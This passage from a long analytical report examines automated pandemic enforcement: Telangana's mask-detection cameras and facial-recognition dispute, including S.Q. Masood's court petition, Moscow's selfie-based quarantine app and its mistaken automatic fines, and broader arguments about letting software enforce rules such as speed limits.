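| Rachakonda commissionerate | 1,712 | Yes |
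| Rest of Telangana | 33,865 | No |

If every case in the three commissionerates had begun with a camera, cameras would account for 11,525 cases, or 25% of the total. The true share was probably lower, because officers there could also stop people without the cameras, and the system was still unfinished the day after the announcement. The cameras could easily have detected enough bare faces, since 335 cameras would have needed only 1.4 cases each per day to account for all 11,525. Finding the people was harder, because a patrol had to reach pedestrians before they walked away.

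The police brought the other 33,865 cases without the software, so the state could have had a very large number of mask cases even without the cameras.

Later figures give a somewhat better idea of the cameras' share of mask fines. In April 2021 a senior officer told Telangana Today that the police were booking people both from camera images and manually. By then about 2,000 cameras had the software, according to Security Today. The police issued 62,711 mask fines in the first eleven days of January 2022. The Hindu reported that fines in the Hyderabad, Cyberabad and Rachakonda commissionerates came from camera footage, while officers in the other districts photographed people with tablets. Hyderabad had the most fines of any area, 16,569, so the cameras accounted for at least 26% of the total. Cyberabad and Rachakonda each had no more than that, so the cameras' share was at most 79%.

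Enforcement was heaviest during the second wave. The police told the High Court that they had registered 339,412 mask cases from 1 to 14 May 2021, about 24,000 a day, compared with about 1,900 a day in May 2020. They also said they had collected 310 million rupees, which would be 91% of the fines if everyone owed 1,000 rupees. That share is surprisingly high, since only about 22% of people in January 2022 had paid within the eleven days. The 2021 figure may therefore include fines that the police had imposed but not yet received.

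### The dispute over facial recognition

ThePrint reported that the mask system used facial recognition, but Srinath Reddy denied it. He said the software "does not recognise the person" and only picked out people without masks. His account is plausible, because police could get a person's name from a patrol or a number plate. However, V.C. Sajjanar, the police commissioner of Cyberabad, told reporters in 2021 that the system worked through "facial recognition and various artificial intelligence algorithms", according to Security Today. He may have been using "facial recognition" loosely, as many people did.

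Critics were not reassured, partly because the police already had software for matching faces. Since 2018 officers had carried an app called TSCOP on phones and tablets. It could compare a photograph with a national police database of offenders, wanted people and missing people, which Coda Story reported contained 5.3 million images. In *Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions*, Jain (2022) reported that officers used a mobile app to photograph people without masks and could also scan pictures against a criminal database. Even if the street cameras identified nobody, an officer could run a face search on a photograph taken for a mask case. That would be function creep, and only the officer's restraint and the police's internal rules could prevent it.

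Devdutta Mukhopadhyay, a lawyer at the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, argued that the technology was also unreliable. She cited the 78% accuracy that Telangana's election commission reported when it used facial recognition to check voters' identities in local elections. She expected street cameras to do worse because the police cannot control the angle, lighting or distance.

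The 78% figure says nothing about mask detection, but it's a fair warning about matching faces, because the conditions at a polling station are favourable. The voter stands still, and the software only has to compare one face with one identity document. A police search compares one face with millions. Suppose the software wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million. A search of 5.3 million images would still return, on average,

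5,300,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 5.3 wrong matches

In a demonstration in January 2022, an official in Hyderabad scanned a female reporter's face with a facial recognition app. Within seconds it returned five possible matches with criminals, three of them men. The app may show the closest faces it can find, however poor the resemblance. An officer would easily reject the three men but would find it harder to rule out the two women.

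### How masks affect face matching

Face-matching software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and calculates the distance between two lists. One common formula is

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

where a and b are the lists for the two pictures. If d is below a set threshold, the software reports a match. A mask hides part of the face and changes the numbers, so a person's masked picture may end up too far from their own unmasked one. The operator can raise the threshold to recover these missed matches, but then more strangers will match too.

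In *Mask-up*, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2024) tested 13 face-matching programs on 14,722 pictures with digitally added masks. In the easier test, each program compared a portrait with a masked copy of the same portrait. In the harder test, it compared a masked picture of a celebrity with different photographs of that celebrity and of two other people of the same sex and race. The table gives six programs' results for N-95 masks.

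| Program | Same portrait, 142 people from India | Different photographs, celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 100% | 92% |
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 13% |
| VGG-Face | 83% | 76% |
| DLib | 72% | 73% |
| Face++ | 54% | 10% |
| OpenFace | 7% | 1% |

The programs differ so much that some fail on masked faces while others do not. The police have not said which software TSCOP uses, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to it. The harder test is more realistic, though a street search would involve far more than four photographs.

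Errors were also unequal across groups, and the size of the gap varied widely between programs. In high-quality American portraits, Face++ matched white men in blue cloth masks 57 percentage points more often than Black men in the same masks, while Amazon's program had no gap. In a more varied collection covering seven ethnic groups, VGG-Face did worst on Indian men in N-95 masks, about 8 points below its best result, but Indian men were among the groups Amazon's program matched best. The collections do not label religion or caste, so these results cannot show whether the software makes more errors on Muslims or people from lower castes.

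These percentages measure only how often a program found the right person, not how often it matched a masked person with a stranger, the error that could get an innocent person detained.

Having a person check the match may not help much. Jaiswal and colleagues showed 85 volunteers 20 masked faces each, with three unmasked photographs to compare with each face. On average, the volunteers matched about 8 of the 20 correctly. They were untrained and the pictures were small, so trained officers with larger pictures might do better.

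Masks make faces harder to match, which gives police a reason to ask people to take them off. Mask cases also produced unusually useful pictures, because a person photographed for not wearing a mask is showing their whole face.

### S.Q. Masood's petition

On 19 May 2021, during the second wave, police in Hyderabad stopped the activist S.Q. Masood as he rode home on his scooter with his father-in-law. According to his account in The Record's *Meet the man who sued an Indian state over police facial recognition*, two officers told both men to remove their masks for a photograph, and about a dozen officers nearby were stopping other riders for the same purpose. He says he asked why but got no answer. In South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance* (2023), he recalls asking why they wanted his mask off when they were fining other people for not wearing one.

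Masood refused to take off his mask, and an officer photographed him anyway with a tablet, according to The Wire. The News Minute's *No mass surveillance using facial recognition in Hyderabad, top cop tells HC* instead reports his allegation that police made him pull the mask down, which would have made his face easier to match.

The officers may have wanted the photograph for a petty case rather than a face search. The News Minute reported that month that police were making people remove their masks for photographs in such cases. The picture of Masood also included his number plate, and he assumed at first that he would get a fine, but none came. He wrote to the police commissioner, and on 31 May he sent a legal notice that the Internet Freedom Foundation had helped draft. When the police did not answer, he sued the state. On 3 January 2022 the Telangana High Court asked the state to respond.

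The Wire and Bar and Bench set out the petition's arguments:

- **No legal basis.** In a 2017 case called Puttaswamy, India's Supreme Court held that the state may restrict privacy only under a law, and only in a reasonable and proportionate way. A 1920 law on identifying prisoners let police photograph people they had arrested or a court had convicted, and Masood was neither.
- **Disproportionate use.** The state had to show that its use of facial recognition was targeted and that it had probable cause. Masood argued that it was conducting mass surveillance instead.
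- **No safeguards.** Nothing in the rules prevented misuse of the photographs.
- **Unequal treatment.** The technology makes more errors about marginalised groups, so using it violates the constitutional right to equality.

The first argument resembles the one that stopped police drone flights in Paris, where the court also required a legal text. But Masood asked for much more than the French groups did. He sought a ban on police facial recognition for any purpose, and a suspension while the case was pending. He also had less evidence. The state had refused his side's requests for information about its systems, so the petition relied on news reports.

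In an affidavit, C.V. Anand, Hyderabad's police commissioner, rejected all the allegations. He wrote that the police used facial recognition only on people who were acting suspiciously or might be involved in a crime, and that the tool worked separately from the city's cameras. Only authorised officers could use it, and the system recorded every use. He said that officers from the Mirchowk police station had been checking for breaches of COVID-19 rules and had booked 44 people, and that Masood was not among them.

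That last point may help Masood more than the police, because the officer's decision to photograph him is harder to explain if he had broken no rule. The commissioner does not seem to have said in the reply what happened to the picture. MediaNama reviewed the affidavit and found no explanation of what made a person suspicious or what the safeguards against misuse were.

The legal powers that Anand cited also do not fit the case well. The first was the police's general duty to prevent serious offences, which contains no provision for photographing people who have done nothing wrong. The second was the 1920 law on prisoners. The third was a 2022 law on identifying suspects and convicts, which cannot have authorised the photograph of Masood because police stopped him in 2021.

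At a press conference on 21 December 2022, Anand said, "We don't use FRS as it amounts to human rights violation," referring to facial recognition systems. South First contrasted this with his affidavit, which defended the systems as legal.

The police have also said that they do not keep every photograph. Srinath Reddy told Coda Story that the app did not save pictures without a match, and Anand told Jain that the police deleted pictures of mask offenders once they were sure a court would not need them. These assurances may not cover Masood's picture, because he was not booked and nobody has told him whether an officer ran a search. He cannot check whether the police kept it. If the court ordered the police to disclose the app's records, those would be better evidence than the assurances.

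The case was still pending in January 2023, and no ruling seems to have followed by December 2026. The Supreme Court may rule on the issue first. In August 2026 it agreed to hear a petition from A.A. Rahim, a member of parliament, about the alleged use of facial recognition on student protesters in Delhi. The Hitavada's *SC agrees to hear plea against Police’s use of ‘facial recognition’* (2026) reports that Rahim, like Masood, argues that police need a specific law before using the technology. His petition also covers newer equipment, including face-scanning spectacles. The court joined it to earlier petitions on the issue and asked the central government and the Delhi police to respond, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026).

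### Who gets stopped and filmed

Masood feared harassment if the software confused him with someone else, according to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*. He explained that he is Muslim and has worked with minority groups that the police often target.

His fear would be reasonable even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, because people who are stopped more often have more chances of a wrong match. Suppose that 1% of scans wrongly match the person with a suspect, and that errors are independent. Someone whom police scan once a year has a 1% chance of a wrong match that year. For someone whom they scan once a month, it is

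1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

Divij Joshi, a technology policy researcher, told Coda Story that facial recognition worsens the biases already in police databases. If police have arrested more people from one community, the software will compare members of that community with more people who resemble them.

Some evidence, mostly testimony, suggests that police stopped people unequally. Police stopped Masood in a mainly Muslim neighbourhood, and The Record describes a history of illegal night-time searches in poor areas where Muslims and immigrants live. Srinivas Kodali, a researcher who has long studied Telangana's police, said that such checks fall mostly on poor people, Muslims, Dalits (people from the lowest castes) and Christians. He added that police might check the driver of a car but not the passenger. Quotas that let officers choose whom to stop also leave a great deal of room for prejudice. A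 man whom police scanned before the pandemic told Coda Story that the officers said they had to check 50 to 100 people a day, choosing "whoever looked suspicious to them".

Amnesty International's researchers found videos of dozens of incidents between November 2019 and July 2021 in which Hyderabad police photographed people in the street without explaining why. The videos show that Masood's experience was not unique, but not which groups police stopped most, because they include only incidents that somebody filmed and posted.

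The evidence about cameras is weaker. In Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad*, volunteers mapped the visible cameras in two neighbourhoods and estimated that they covered 53.7% of Kala Pathar and 62.7% of Kishan Bagh. (The areas given for Kishan Bagh work out to about 67%.) The project did not map a richer neighbourhood for comparison, so it does not show that cameras were concentrated in poor or Muslim areas. It also counted cameras whether or not they worked. The News Minute reports that, in reply to a request from Masood, the authorities listed 10,597 cameras in the city, of which 4,402 were out of order.

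Mask fines could be unequal even if officers were not prejudiced and the software made no errors. The January 2022 fines in the three commissionerates went to people on two-wheelers, whose faces are easier to film than those of people inside cars. The fines therefore probably fell more heavily on people who could not afford a car, and a fixed fine of 1,000 rupees already takes a larger share of a poor person's income.

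A wrong match can have much worse consequences than a fine. In *Telangana*, the researcher Kodali describes the death in February 2023 of Mohammed Khadeer, a 35-year-old man from the town of Medak. Police had detained him because his features matched those of a suspect in a jewellery theft, and he died in hospital after they allegedly tortured him. Kodali writes that he was innocent. The case did not involve masks, and the alleged torture, not the match, would have caused his death. But it shows why a person with no criminal record might object to a search of his photograph.

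The police could settle much of the argument about unequal stops with their own data. If the system records every use of facial recognition, as Anand told the court, they could publish the number of searches by police station and the share that led to an arrest. Many searches with few arrests in Muslim neighbourhoods would support Masood's complaint, while similar figures across the city would weaken it.

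## Automatic fines for quarantine breaches in Moscow

In spring 2020, Moscow's city government made people with COVID-19 install Social Monitoring, a phone app that checked whether they were at home. Patients could be fined 4,000 rubles (about $56) for missing one request for a selfie, apparently without anyone reviewing the case, whereas in Telangana a patrol could let someone go or a court could set the fine. According to the Associated Press' *Virus-tracking app angers 1000s in Moscow with fines* (2020), the city issued about 54,000 fines worth $3 million in little over a month, when the app had nearly 70,000 registered users.

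### How the app worked

Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the city put the app online at the end of March, soon took it down for changes and brought it back in April. The Mayor of Moscow's *О внесении изменений в указ Мэра Москвы от 5 марта 2020 г* (2020), a decree of 21 May, sets out who had to accept electronic monitoring: people with COVID-19, those who lived with them and, from 22 April, people with a suspected infection or symptoms of any acute respiratory illness, such as a cold.

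Orlova and Morris, in *Пандемия в (без)умном городе*, a study of the digital tools that Moscow used during its lockdown, describe most of the procedure:

1. A doctor gave the patient a quarantine form to sign. One line in small print required the patient to install the app.
2. The patient had 24 hours to install and activate it.
3. The app sent the phone's location to a city server.
4. Several times a day, at random, it sent a notification asking for a selfie. The patient had an hour to take one in the app.
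5. The city counted a location away from home, a missing selfie or a failure to install the app as a breach of quarantine.
6. Each breach led to a fine of 4,000 rubles, and the fines added up. Some patients owed 72,000 to 80,000 rubles.

Location tracking showed only where the phone was, and a patient could go out without it, so the app also asked for selfies. But a patient at home could miss a selfie request because they were asleep, the app had crashed or the notification had never arrived.

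The form did not explain how to use the app or what could trigger a fine, and Human Rights Watch notes that patients who refused to sign it risked forced hospitalisation. Doctors also had patients' family members sign it. Under the decree, people living with someone who had only cold symptoms could go to the nearest shop or walk a dog within 100 m of home. If such a relative had installed the app, a permitted trip could look like a breach.

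### Whether anyone checked the fines

*Russian courts of general jurisdiction* (2022), a report by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, explains that fines under Moscow's own code of offences were imposed by a city inspectorate or issued by the system "in automatic mode", rather than imposed by courts. Human Rights Watch and Orlova and Morris also describe the app's fines as automatic. None of these sources mentions an official reviewing a missed selfie before the fine was issued, and an inspectorate's name on a notice would not show that an inspector had read it.

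The mistakes suggest that nobody checked the fines, or that the checks were superficial. Svetlana Bystrova, who was at home with flu-like symptoms, told the Associated Press that she had never installed the app but had received four fines, two of them because the app had detected her outside her apartment. The city also used cameras in courtyards and entrances to enforce quarantine, so one of them might have detected her. If so, the notices cited the wrong evidence, and an official reading them should have caught the error.

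A small staff could have checked every fine. The city issued about 1,500 fines a day, assuming that "little over a month" means 35 days. At five minutes each, this would have taken about 130 hours a day, or 16 people working eight-hour shifts.

### How patients at home got fined

Technical failures led to some of the largest bills. Maria Alexeyeva, a nurse who caught the virus at work, stayed at home, kept in touch with her doctors and installed the app, but it crashed when she tried to take a photo. She struggled with it for days while ill, sometimes waiting on hold for hours to reach technical support. At the end of her quarantine she found that she had 11 fines totaling $620, more than her monthly wage. Another user, Vladimir Perevalov, said he got three fines although the app had never sent him a notification.

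Even a low failure rate could have produced a very large number of fines. Suppose that each of 70,000 users received four requests a day for two weeks, or 56 in all. That makes 3.92 million requests. If 1% of them failed because of a crash or a lost notification, the system would issue

3,920,000 × 0.01 = 39,200 fines

to people who had done nothing wrong, almost three quarters of the number that the city actually issued. The real number of requests and the real failure rate are unknown, but the example shows that the city did not need tens of thousands of quarantine-breakers to reach 54,000 fines.

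Other patients were asleep when the request came. *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain* includes an account from Marina Khublarova, a mother of seven, who told Luxmoore that the app asked her for a selfie every two hours, day and night. By 24 May, the developer was answering complaints with a standard reply that requests came only between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. Orlova and Morris mention a woman who received two fines for missing requests at 8:33 and 8:34 in the morning, so either the city introduced these hours later or the app did not keep to them. Fines could also add up quickly, since the two requests she missed a minute apart counted as separate breaches.

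The app sometimes misjudged where a phone was, even when its owner hadn't moved. GPS signals are weak indoors, so a phone on a bedside table can appear to be in the street. Journalists reported that one couple got fines for stepping onto their balcony.

Some fines covered days when the patient should not have been monitored. Hospital patients were exempt, but Khublarova's two fines were for 30 April, the day an ambulance took her to hospital. Grigory Sakharov received two of his six fines for days when he was in hospital with pneumonia and had not yet installed the app. The journalist Alexander Murashev told Euronews that he was fined for not using the app during a period before its release.

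The best-known mistake involved Irina Karabulatova, a university professor who had been bedridden for about a year. A doctor visited her at home and diagnosed an acute respiratory infection, not COVID-19. She asked why she needed the app when she could not leave the house. According to Human Rights Watch, the doctor said she probably didn't but had to sign the form anyway. She tried several times to install the app, failed, and was fined. In Meduza's *Self-quarantined Moscow professor says she was fined*, she complained that the city had promised phones to people who could not run the app. The promise was for people diagnosed with COVID-19, so it may not have covered her.

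After her story made national news, officials cancelled her fines and apologised. Meduza reports that they had concluded she never violated self-quarantine. This was true, but she had not installed the app, which the city treated as a violation in itself. The city fined patients the same amount for leaving home as for failing to prove by phone that they were there. Many patients broke only the phone rule, often because they couldn't comply with it.

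The decree required patients with ordinary colds to quarantine, so those who went out broke the rule, and their fines were not false positives. But the city was punishing some people for the risk of spreading a virus they did not have.

### What the 468 cancelled fines show

The city cancelled 468 fines because the app had asked for selfies in the middle of the night. That is

468 / 54,000 ≈ 0.9%

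of the total. It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 99.1% were correct, because these cancellations covered only one cause of error, and one that was easy to find. The city could search its own server for requests sent at night. It could not find crashes that way, since a crashed app and a patient who had gone out both left a missing selfie.

The figure is therefore a lower bound on the share of fines that were unjustified. It does not prove that everyone whose fine was cancelled had been at home, because the city cancelled those fines over the unreasonable hour of the request, without establishing where anyone was.

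Complaints give a somewhat higher estimate. By the end of May the authorities had received more than 2,500, or about one for every 22 fines. Some complaints were presumably unjustified, but others covered several fines, and many people may have paid without complaining, so the true error rate could be well above 5%. The city could have measured it to within about five percentage points by thoroughly investigating 400 fines drawn at random.

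The figures are also hard to reconcile. According to Orlova and Morris, officials said they had fined one in nine monitored people. One ninth of 70,000 users is about 7,800 people, who would have had seven fines each on average. Human Rights Watch reports that only 30% of those fined got more than one. If both figures are right, the people with several fines averaged about 21 each, more than the 18 to 20 fines that made up the largest bills mentioned above. One possible explanation is that many fines went to people who had never registered and so were not among the 70,000.

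### The city's defence

Officials insisted that the fines were justified and had gone to people who repeatedly violated quarantine. Eduard Lysenko, head of the city's information technology department, said that "no fines were issued by mistake" and that infected people had a responsibility towards everyone else. Sergei Sobyanin, the mayor, argued that without the app people who were really ill would have been walking around streets and shops, and credited it with saving tens of thousands of lives.

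The general argument for monitoring was strong. By the end of May, Moscow had nearly half of Russia's more than 414,000 recorded cases, there was no vaccine, and officers would have risked infection by visiting tens of thousands of patients. Some patients surely went out, and the app probably kept others at home. But the city does not seem to have published evidence of how many lives the app saved, such as a comparison of how often patients went out before and after installing it.

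The defence of the fines is much weaker. If 30% of the people fined had several fines, then 70% had only one, so most were not repeat offenders even by the app's count. The 468 cancellations are also hard to reconcile with Lysenko's statement. He may have meant that the software had worked as designed, but a request at 3 a.m. is still unreasonable.

### Disproving the app's record

Alexei Nemeryuk, the mayor's deputy chief of staff, ruled out an amnesty because people could appeal their fines. Leonid Solovyov of the legal aid group Apologia Protesta was helping more than 100 people with fines. He told Euronews that appealing was difficult because the authorities relied only on data from the app and the person fined had to prove that they had done nothing wrong.

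In an ordinary dispute about a fine, an officer says what they saw and the accused can question the officer's account. Here the accusation was usually that something, such as a photo, had not arrived, and the patient had to show that it had been sent or that the app had prevented it. Until November 2020, the app had no history where users could check which photos it had sent. The table lists evidence that might have cleared a patient and who was likely to have it.

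| Reason for the fine | Evidence that could disprove it | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing selfie | A log of requests, photos and crashes | Mostly the city, if anyone |
| Phone located away from home | Video from the building's entrance | The city's camera archive |
| Breach during a hospital stay | Admission records | The hospital |
| App not installed | A phone that could not run it | The patient |

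When the fine was for a missing selfie or for being away from home, the city could have checked the facts more easily than the patient could. For evidence, patients took screenshots, recorded their calls to technical support and asked the city for video from the cameras at their entrances. One user wrote that the video archive would release the recordings for the days in question. Such video could help a great deal, but showing that someone never left a building means going through hours of it for a single fine.

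The delay in notifying people made it harder still. Khublarova's letter about 30 April arrived on 19 May, and Alexeyeva learned of her fines only when her quarantine ended. A warning after the first missed selfie would give someone the chance to call for help or borrow another phone before missing more. Someone who hears about it weeks later may also no longer remember what happened at a particular hour.

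In mid-May Vladimir Gromak, who had received two fines he considered unfounded, started an online volunteer community called "Fined for falling ill". It had about 6,000 members by the end of the month and shared standard documents that people could adapt to appeal their fines in court.

Poland's quarantine app also combined location data with facial recognition. According to Orlova and Morris, its early users preferred it to surprise visits from the police. A missing selfie doesn't show whether a patient has left home, but police can check by going to the door. Moscow could have sent someone or telephoned before issuing a fine.

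### Who was hit hardest

The app worked best for healthy people with new phones, but its users were people whom a doctor considered ill and those who lived with them. Orlova and Morris collected complaints from online app stores, where the app's average rating was close to the minimum of one star. Users described silent notifications and batteries that drained so fast that they had to keep their phones plugged in. A woman in the 29th week of pregnancy complained that she could not get enough sleep. Another patient told the media that she was fined for missing a request after she fell asleep in the ambulance on her way to hospital.

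Older people and those with cheap or old phones had more trouble installing the app and keeping it running. A patient with an unreliable phone could receive the same fixed fine several times, regardless of income or circumstances. By contrast, Russian courts that handled breaches of pandemic rules under national law could consider circumstances, and they gave a warning instead of a fine in 35% of the cases where they imposed a punishment, according to OVD-Info.

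Human Rights Watch reports that the app kept running until ten days after a patient obtained a certificate that their sick leave had ended. Patients had to go to a clinic to get the certificate, and the app could also register that trip as a breach.

### Objections to the scheme

On 21 May, Human Rights Watch called on the city to drop the app. It objected to the mistaken fines and to the app's access to calls, network information and other data not obviously needed to check someone's location. It also considered storing tracking data for a year disproportionate for a two-week quarantine. Officials contradicted one another about when the data would be deleted. Meduza's *Moscow's digital permit system to delete personal data only after conclusion of lawsuits* reports that Lysenko had promised deletion within ten days of the end of a user's quarantine, while Nemeryuk said the city would wait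 until all the lawsuits were over.

On 18 May the newspaper Kommersant reported that anyone could search a database of government fines and find the names and passport details of thousands of people accused of breaking self-isolation. A patient fined because their app had crashed could therefore have their personal details exposed as well.

Hugh Williamson of Human Rights Watch warned that the app could discourage people from seeking tests or medical care. Khublarova came under monitoring because she had reported her symptoms and taken a test. Someone with the same symptoms who told no one would not have had to use the app, send selfies or pay fines. If fear of fines kept such people away from doctors, the city would have missed the infections it most needed to find, and the patients would have gone without treatment.

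The argument is plausible, especially for mild symptoms, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happened. Researchers could have looked for a drop in calls to doctors after Moscow extended the rule to people with colds in late April, although the epidemic was also changing the number of calls.

The presidential human rights council, which advises Russia's president, urged officials to cancel all the fines. Its chairman said in July that almost 100,000 people had been fined, and that a system which acts as a state inspector has to work perfectly before anyone uses it. No human inspector would meet that standard. A more modest requirement, either a warning before the first fine or a check of each disputed fine at the city's expense, would have prevented much of the harm. The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, rejected the council's proposal for an amnesty.

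### Appeals and the end of the scheme

More than 200 people had gone to court by the end of May. Doing so was difficult because Moscow's courts restricted access until 9 June and the city's stay-at-home order made no exception for going to court. The Supreme Court had also ruled that the pandemic did not suspend the deadlines for appeals.

By 11 June, courts had dismissed every known case they had reviewed about the city's digital travel passes and automatic fines for breaking self-isolation. OVD-Info found that judges were at first willing to uphold automatic fines because of the extraordinary circumstances. A group of municipal deputies challenged the part of Moscow's code that allowed such fines, and the Moscow City Court also rejected a lawsuit against these provisions. The city could therefore keep issuing fines without a person deciding each case.

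Some people had more success with later appeals. By 16 October, Moscow's courts had received 57,000 appeals against fines for breaking self-isolation, had overturned more than 14,000 of the fines and had closed another 8,000 cases. Most of these appeals probably did not involve the app, since in July the courts had 24,500 complaints about fines under the travel pass system and only 425 about Social Monitoring. The success rate for the app's users is unknown. Their 425 complaints were few compared with 54,000 fines, perhaps because 4,000 rubles was not worth a lawsuit to someone recovering from pneumonia.

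Moscow lifted most of its lockdown on 9 June 2020 but kept the app for people with symptoms. In November the developers added a history of submitted photos for iPhones, and a partial version for Android phones followed about a month later. Users still could not see a record of the photo requests, so a patient who had never received a request had no better way to prove it than in May. The app was still in use that December, and it is unclear when the city retired it.

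In May 2022 Sobyanin announced an amnesty for pandemic fines because incomes were falling. According to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Lifts Covid Fines to Prop Up Falling Incomes* (2022), the city would stop collecting unpaid fines and refund 13.6 billion rubles to residents and businesses. Even businesses that had knowingly broken the rules could get refunds. But the amnesty excluded people who had not followed orders to self-quarantine, so patients fined because the app had crashed could not get their money back unless the city or a court had already cancelled the fine. Refunding the app's fines too would have cost comparatively little, since those issued up to May 2020 came to 216 million rubles, less than 2% of the planned refunds.

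## What is lost and gained when a machine enforces a rule

In Moscow, software fined people for failing to send a selfie, apparently without anyone considering the case. In Tunis, an officer speaking through a robot let a man go out for cigarettes during lockdown. Long before the pandemic, lawyers and engineers were arguing about whether it is better to enforce rules by software or by an officer's judgment, mostly using speed limits and red lights as examples. The pandemic cases make it possible to check some of their assumptions.

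### Arguments for delegation

Equal treatment is the most principled reason for letting machines enforce rules. The argument has three premises:

1. People who break a rule in the same way should face the same response.
2. Officers often respond differently, because of prejudice, mood or a heavy workload.
3. Software applies the same test to everyone.

Few people would dispute premise 1, and the testimony about street stops in Hyderabad supports premise 2. Premise 3 holds for the calculation but not always for its results. In tests, one mask detector wrongly flagged masked people with dark skin twice as often as those with light skin. Moscow's app applied the same rule to all users, but those with old phones were more likely to break it. A developer can at least measure such differences before the software fines anyone, which is very hard to do with thousands of officers.

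Machines also do not tire, and software can watch far more cameras than any staff could. But this saves labour only if watching takes up most of the time. In Telangana, patrols still had to find the person the software had flagged before that person walked away, and in Singapore a patrol with Spot needed more people than an ordinary patrol.

Protecting officers from infection and violence is a good reason to put a machine between them and the public, but it doesn't justify letting the machine make the decisions. In Tunis, PGuard protected officers and left every decision to them. Moscow had a better case for automation because it had tens of thousands of patients to check. Checking 70,000 users four times a day by phone would have taken 280,000 calls daily. That volume justifies automating the checks but not the fines, since a small staff could have reviewed every fine.

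Finally, a machine can record what happened better than an officer can remember it. This helps the accused only if they can see the record and it covers the disputed point. Moscow's app registered that no selfie had arrived but gave patients no way to show why. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), the systems used by benefits agencies in the United States lacked audit trails that could have helped people find the reason for a decision.

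### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

The oldest objection is that no rule fits every case. Hartzog and colleagues trace it to Plato, who wrote that people and their actions differ too much for any law to be best for all of them. Legislators accept this because they expect officers and judges to make exceptions. Someone who speeds to get an injured person to hospital, for example, may have a defence of necessity. Software makes only the exceptions that a programmer included, and nobody can list every exception in advance.

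A second difficulty in the pandemic cases was that cameras could not detect who lived together, though distance rules often had a written exception for people who did. A longer list of exceptions would not have helped. The objection is weak for other rules, such as those on bicycle parking, because an owner with a good excuse can explain it afterwards, if somebody will listen.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

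In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented at Stanford in April 2013, Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti used speeding to test how much judgement even a simple rule requires. Speeding is a strict liability offence, which means that the driver's knowledge and intentions do not matter, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains. A program should therefore only have to compare the car's speed with the limit.

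The team asked 52 programmers to write software that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that they were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks. They worked separately but from the same data: the speed of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute, taken from its on-board computer, and a list of speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand. The instructions differed between three groups:

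- One group had to apply the letter of the law.
- Another had to apply its intent.
- The last received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a spoken briefing on it.

The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets on this one-hour trip, on a route with at most two police cars stationed on any day. The specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

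Suppose the limit is 50 and a sensor records these ten speeds, one per second: 49, 51, 52, 50, 49, 51, 57, 58, 51, 49.

| How the programmer counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above 50 | 6 |
| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above 50 | 2 |
| The same, but ignoring speeds up to 5 over the limit | 1 |
| The same, but ignoring speeds up to 10 over the limit | 0 |

None of these programs has a bug. Legislators never had to specify when one offence ends and the next begins, because an officer with a radar gun takes one reading and writes at most one ticket. Moscow's officials faced the same question when a woman missed two selfie requests a minute apart and the app issued two fines.

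The full range of results overstates how much programmers disagree, because two of the groups had instructions to read the law differently. The programmers were also students without legal training, working on data from a single trip. But the data showed that some tolerance was reasonable, since the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one of the programmers later said they would not drive on roads policed by their own software. The other said she would if she could add a secret exception for herself.

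Robohub also reports that the researchers warned authorities against leaving outside contractors to turn laws into code, because seemingly minor details require decisions by someone with the power to make rules. They also wanted a body to set standards for such systems, and they wanted the public to be able to inspect the code.

AI models now write this kind of code, and their versions also conflict. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine AI-written versions of ten provisions of EU law. For each pair of versions, a program searched for combinations of facts on which the two would produce different decisions. Some of the differences matched controversies among legal commentators. The models worked only from the text of each provision, without the guidelines and court rulings that a lawyer would consult, so versions written with those sources might agree more often.

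Small differences in interpretation can have large effects. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites an analysis in which competing readings of Italy's electoral law, applied to data from 2022, led to different members of parliament being elected. It also describes a French program for the income tax rules that passed all 476 usable test cases that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018. Turning a rule into code seems to work much better when the authority decides the hard cases first.

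### When nearly every breach leads to a fine

Many fines are large because officers catch so few people. A simple model of deterrence multiplies the fine F by the chance p of getting caught:

expected cost of a breach = p × F

If a fine is 1,000 rupees and the police catch one breach in 50, each breach costs 20 rupees on average. If cameras catch every breach, the average rises to 1,000 rupees, 50 times as much, even though the law has not changed. To keep the average the same, an authority would have to cut the fine to 20 rupees. Small, certain fines might even work better, since drivers seem to respond much more to getting a ticket at all than to its size.

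Some rules are strict because people expect weak enforcement. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren calls this combination "optimal hypocrisy". His example is a Maryland highway with a 55-mile-per-hour limit, where a driver who obeyed it would risk being hit from behind. The strict limit satisfies activists, and the lack of enforcement presumably satisfies everyone else. Perfect enforcement would upset that compromise without any vote on the limit.

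Such enforcement already exists on some roads. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) describes a system that reads number plates at both ends of a tunnel, calculates each car's average speed, and automatically fines every driver who was too fast. Because the system calculates one average for the whole tunnel, each trip can produce only one fine, and there is no need to count separate offences.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. No legislator meant to let most infected people leave home, so near-total detection suits a quarantine better than a speed limit. But Moscow did not adjust its penalty to the number of checks. A fine that is moderate for someone caught once can become very large in total when an app checks several times a day.

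### Repeated errors and divided responsibility

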